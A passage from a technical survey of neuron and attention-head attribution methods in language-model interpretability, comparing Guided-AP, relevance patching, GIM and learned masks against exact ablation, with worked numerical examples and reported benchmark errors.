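Guided-AP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, measures the ablation effects of some neurons exactly and shifts the estimates for the rest by the median error in a sample of the measured neurons. It uses 256 exact runs for each layer and prompt. To choose the sample, it sorts the neurons by the absolute value of their first-order scores, divides them into eight equal groups, and takes eight neurons from each group, for a total of 64. The other 192 runs measure the neurons with the largest absolute scores.

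In a comparison on Gemma-2-9B's MLP neurons, Zhang and colleagues divided the summed errors by the summed sizes of the true effects. The replacement values came from a contrasting prompt. These are the results for the name task:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimates | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact runs for the largest scores | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
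| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact runs for all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly, which supports the argument about running time. Guided-AP had the lowest error of any method except exhaustive measurement. At equal running time, its advantage was smallest on names (17%) and largest on facts (26%).

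These percentages are reductions in an error that, before correction, was already less than 2% of the total effect on all three tasks. An error that small is good evidence that first-order scores estimate neuron patching well, but weaker evidence that they estimate zero ablation well.

When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead of from a representative sample, the correction raised the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on the name task in Gemma-2-9B.

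Rounding may explain part of the shared error. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference effects with a more precise final step, the gains on Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%. Each effect is a difference from the intact network's output, so a rounding error in that output would shift all the effects by the same amount. Correcting such a shift makes the numbers more accurate but doesn't help identify which neurons matter.

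Guided-AP therefore improves estimates of individual neurons' effects much more than it improves the choice of a set of neurons. It applies the same shift to all the unmeasured neurons' scores, so these neurons, which make up 98% of the layer, stay in the same signed order relative to each other, although they can move past the measured ones. The runs never ablate two neurons together, so they don't measure interactions.

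For analyses of many prompts, Zhang and colleagues also learned a separate correction for each attention head from its errors on earlier prompts. Because these corrections differ between heads, they can change the ranking. On facts, they reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. But on names they raised it by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the earlier measurements over-represented prompts on which a head had a large score. Zhang and colleagues did not establish in either model that the corrections helped to identify the ten most important heads.

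### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) takes about as much compute as GxO because it changes only the backward pass. During that pass, it holds constant the normalization divisors, the attention weights and the factor by which each activation function scales its input.

The earlier normalization example, $F = x/\sqrt{x^2 + c^2}$ with $x = 3$ and $c = 1$, shows why this can help. The true ablation effect is 0.949, but GxO gives 0.095 because a small increase in $x$ also increases the divisor. RelP holds the divisor at $\sqrt{10}$, so its gradient is 0.316 and its score equals the true effect.

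The same rule can remove a real effect. In the example with residual parts of length 2, 6 and 3, $F$ is the first neuron's part divided by the total length. The second neuron affects $F$ only by lengthening the vector, and ablating it raises $F$ by 0.269. GxO predicts a rise of 0.210, but RelP predicts no change because it leaves out the effect on the divisor. For the same reason, RelP omits a neuron's effect on where a later head attends.

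Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to trace subject–verb agreement in Pythia models during training. For sentences beginning "The key to the cabinet", they scored neurons by their effect on the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". They treated the scores as hypotheses and tested the highest-ranked neurons together, first by ablating them and then by replacing their values with those from the matching plural sentence. At one stage of Pythia-1B's training, about 21 neurons at the subject's position were enough to account for at least half of the preference for "is" in both tests.

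These joint tests check the chosen set directly, including any interactions among its members, but they can't find an important neuron that the screening step missed. For their final circuit, Yao and colleagues started with the RelP candidates and added a few neurons they had found by other methods, for a total of 21. They then dropped neurons whose removal made little difference to the set and kept 18, along with one attention head.

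Replacing the outputs of these 18 neurons and the head with their averages reduced the model's preference for the correct verb by 78%. Doing the same to the head and all roughly 115,000 neurons in the relevant layers and positions reduced it by 83%. This is strong evidence for the circuit as a whole, but much weaker evidence that RelP ranked the individual neurons correctly, because ablating the head alone already reduced the preference by 67%. Yao and colleagues' joint tests also do not show whether ordinary GxO would have found a worse set.

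RelP still gives both neurons a score of 1 in the earlier chain, where $x = 1$, $y = x$ and $F = y$. Blocking the gradient wherever it passes through another MLP block avoids this double credit. The neuron $y$ then scores 1 and $x$ scores 0, so the scores sum to the effect of ablating both. But the score for $x$ alone is now wrong, since ablating $x$ lowers $F$ by 1.

When a neuron also affects the output directly, blocking can make its score too large. Suppose $F = x + y$, $y = -0.5x$ and $x = 1$. Blocking gives $x$ a score of 1 and $y$ a score of −0.5. The scores correctly sum to the joint effect of 0.5, but the score for $x$ is too large because ablating $x$ alone also lowers $F$ by only 0.5. Blocking works for measuring direct contributions, but it misjudges neurons that act through later MLP blocks. This would matter for Yao and colleagues' circuit, because they found that MLP blocks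 pass information about grammatical number from layer to layer.

A method that works well for sets of components does not necessarily estimate individual effects well. GIM, by Joakim Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through the attention softmax to improve circuit discovery. In Zhang and Wang's tests, it lowered the median error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. But for the five most important heads, it did significantly worse than ordinary first-order scores in 12 of 13 comparisons. On the name task in GPT-2, the error for the top five heads rose from 18.07% to 54.71%.

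The evidence for RelP on neurons has a similar gap, because the earlier comparison with IG tested sets of neurons rather than the effects of ablating single neurons.

### Learning a ranking for sets

Mask learning searches for sets directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component a score and train the scores by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights fixed. Each training step draws a random number $k$ of components to keep and sets component $i$'s mask to

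$$m_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i m_i = k,$$

where $s_i$ is its learned score, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and the algorithm chooses $c_k$ so that the masks sum to $k$. A mask of 1 keeps the component as it is, and a mask of 0 replaces its output with the value from another input. Values in between mix the two. The training loss measures how well the masked model preserves its original answer, and its gradient updates the scores.

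Suppose three neurons have scores of 1, 0 and −1. Their masks are about 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14 for $k = 1$, and 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45 for $k = 2$. A larger $k$ raises every mask without changing the order, so the same scores rank the neurons for every set size, and each larger set contains the smaller ones.

Training starts with equal scores and therefore equal masks, so the components move together between their two values, much as they do in layer IG. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a form of IG with the mean subtracted. Later steps differ from IG because the masks become unequal, and each neuron's gradient is then computed in a network where the low-ranked neurons are mostly off.

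This lets training respond to interactions without estimating them separately. In $F = \min(1, a + b)$ with $a = b = 1$ and replacement values of zero, removing either neuron has no effect while the other is fully on. If training lowers both masks until they sum to less than 1, both gradients become positive and push at least one score back up.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks that included subject–verb agreement and arithmetic. They scored each neuron at each token position, kept the top-ranked neurons, and replaced the others with values from a contrasting prompt. They compared the results with gradient times change in activation, IG and other methods. One measure was how much of the logit difference remained, averaged over set sizes. Learned masks scored highest on this measure for neurons and every other component type tested.

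Arora and colleagues point out two weaknesses in that measure. Large sets dominate the average, and the remaining logit difference can exceed the intact model's, so gains at some sizes can hide losses at others. They therefore added a measure called compactness, which uses the share of prompts where the correct answer still scores higher than the alternative and gives small sets more weight. On compactness, learned masks were ahead of IG or close behind it, depending on the type of component. Training the masks more often on small values of $k$ put them ahead of IG on compactness but made them somewhat worse on the first measure. Their advantage over IG for choosing small sets is therefore less clear than the first measure suggests.

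For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, learned masks chose significantly better sets than a ranking by exact patching of one component at a time. Exact patching measures single effects without approximation error, so such error cannot explain the difference. Interactions between components are a likely reason, though learned masks also have the advantage of being trained on the task that the benchmark tests.

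The method requires much more computation than GxO. Arora and colleagues used 5,000 training steps for their neuron experiments, and each step needs at least one forward and one backward pass, which is equivalent to at least 15,000 forward passes per task. Unlike with exact ablation, the amount of computation does not grow in proportion to the number of neurons, and one ranking applies to a whole dataset.

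Training on partly active neurons can also mislead, because in the final model each neuron is either fully on or replaced. A single ranking can't always give the best set at every size. In $F = ab + 0.6c$, the best single neuron to keep is $c$, but the best pair is $a$ and $b$. This may be a minor problem in practice, because when Arora and colleagues trained two other mask-learning methods separately at different sizes, the sets they found were nearly nested. For a fixed activation ratio of 30%, training could concentrate on values of $k$ near that ratio.

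A ranking learned for a dataset does not adapt to each input. It can identify the neurons used for a task, or neurons to remove permanently, but Song and colleagues choose neurons afresh for every token, and repeating thousands of training steps per token would take far too much computation. Arora and colleagues propose training another network to predict scores for each input, similar to the predictor that Song and colleagues suggest for GxO. This network could be trained on jointly chosen sets of neurons instead of one-shot scores, but its prediction errors would affect which neurons stay on.
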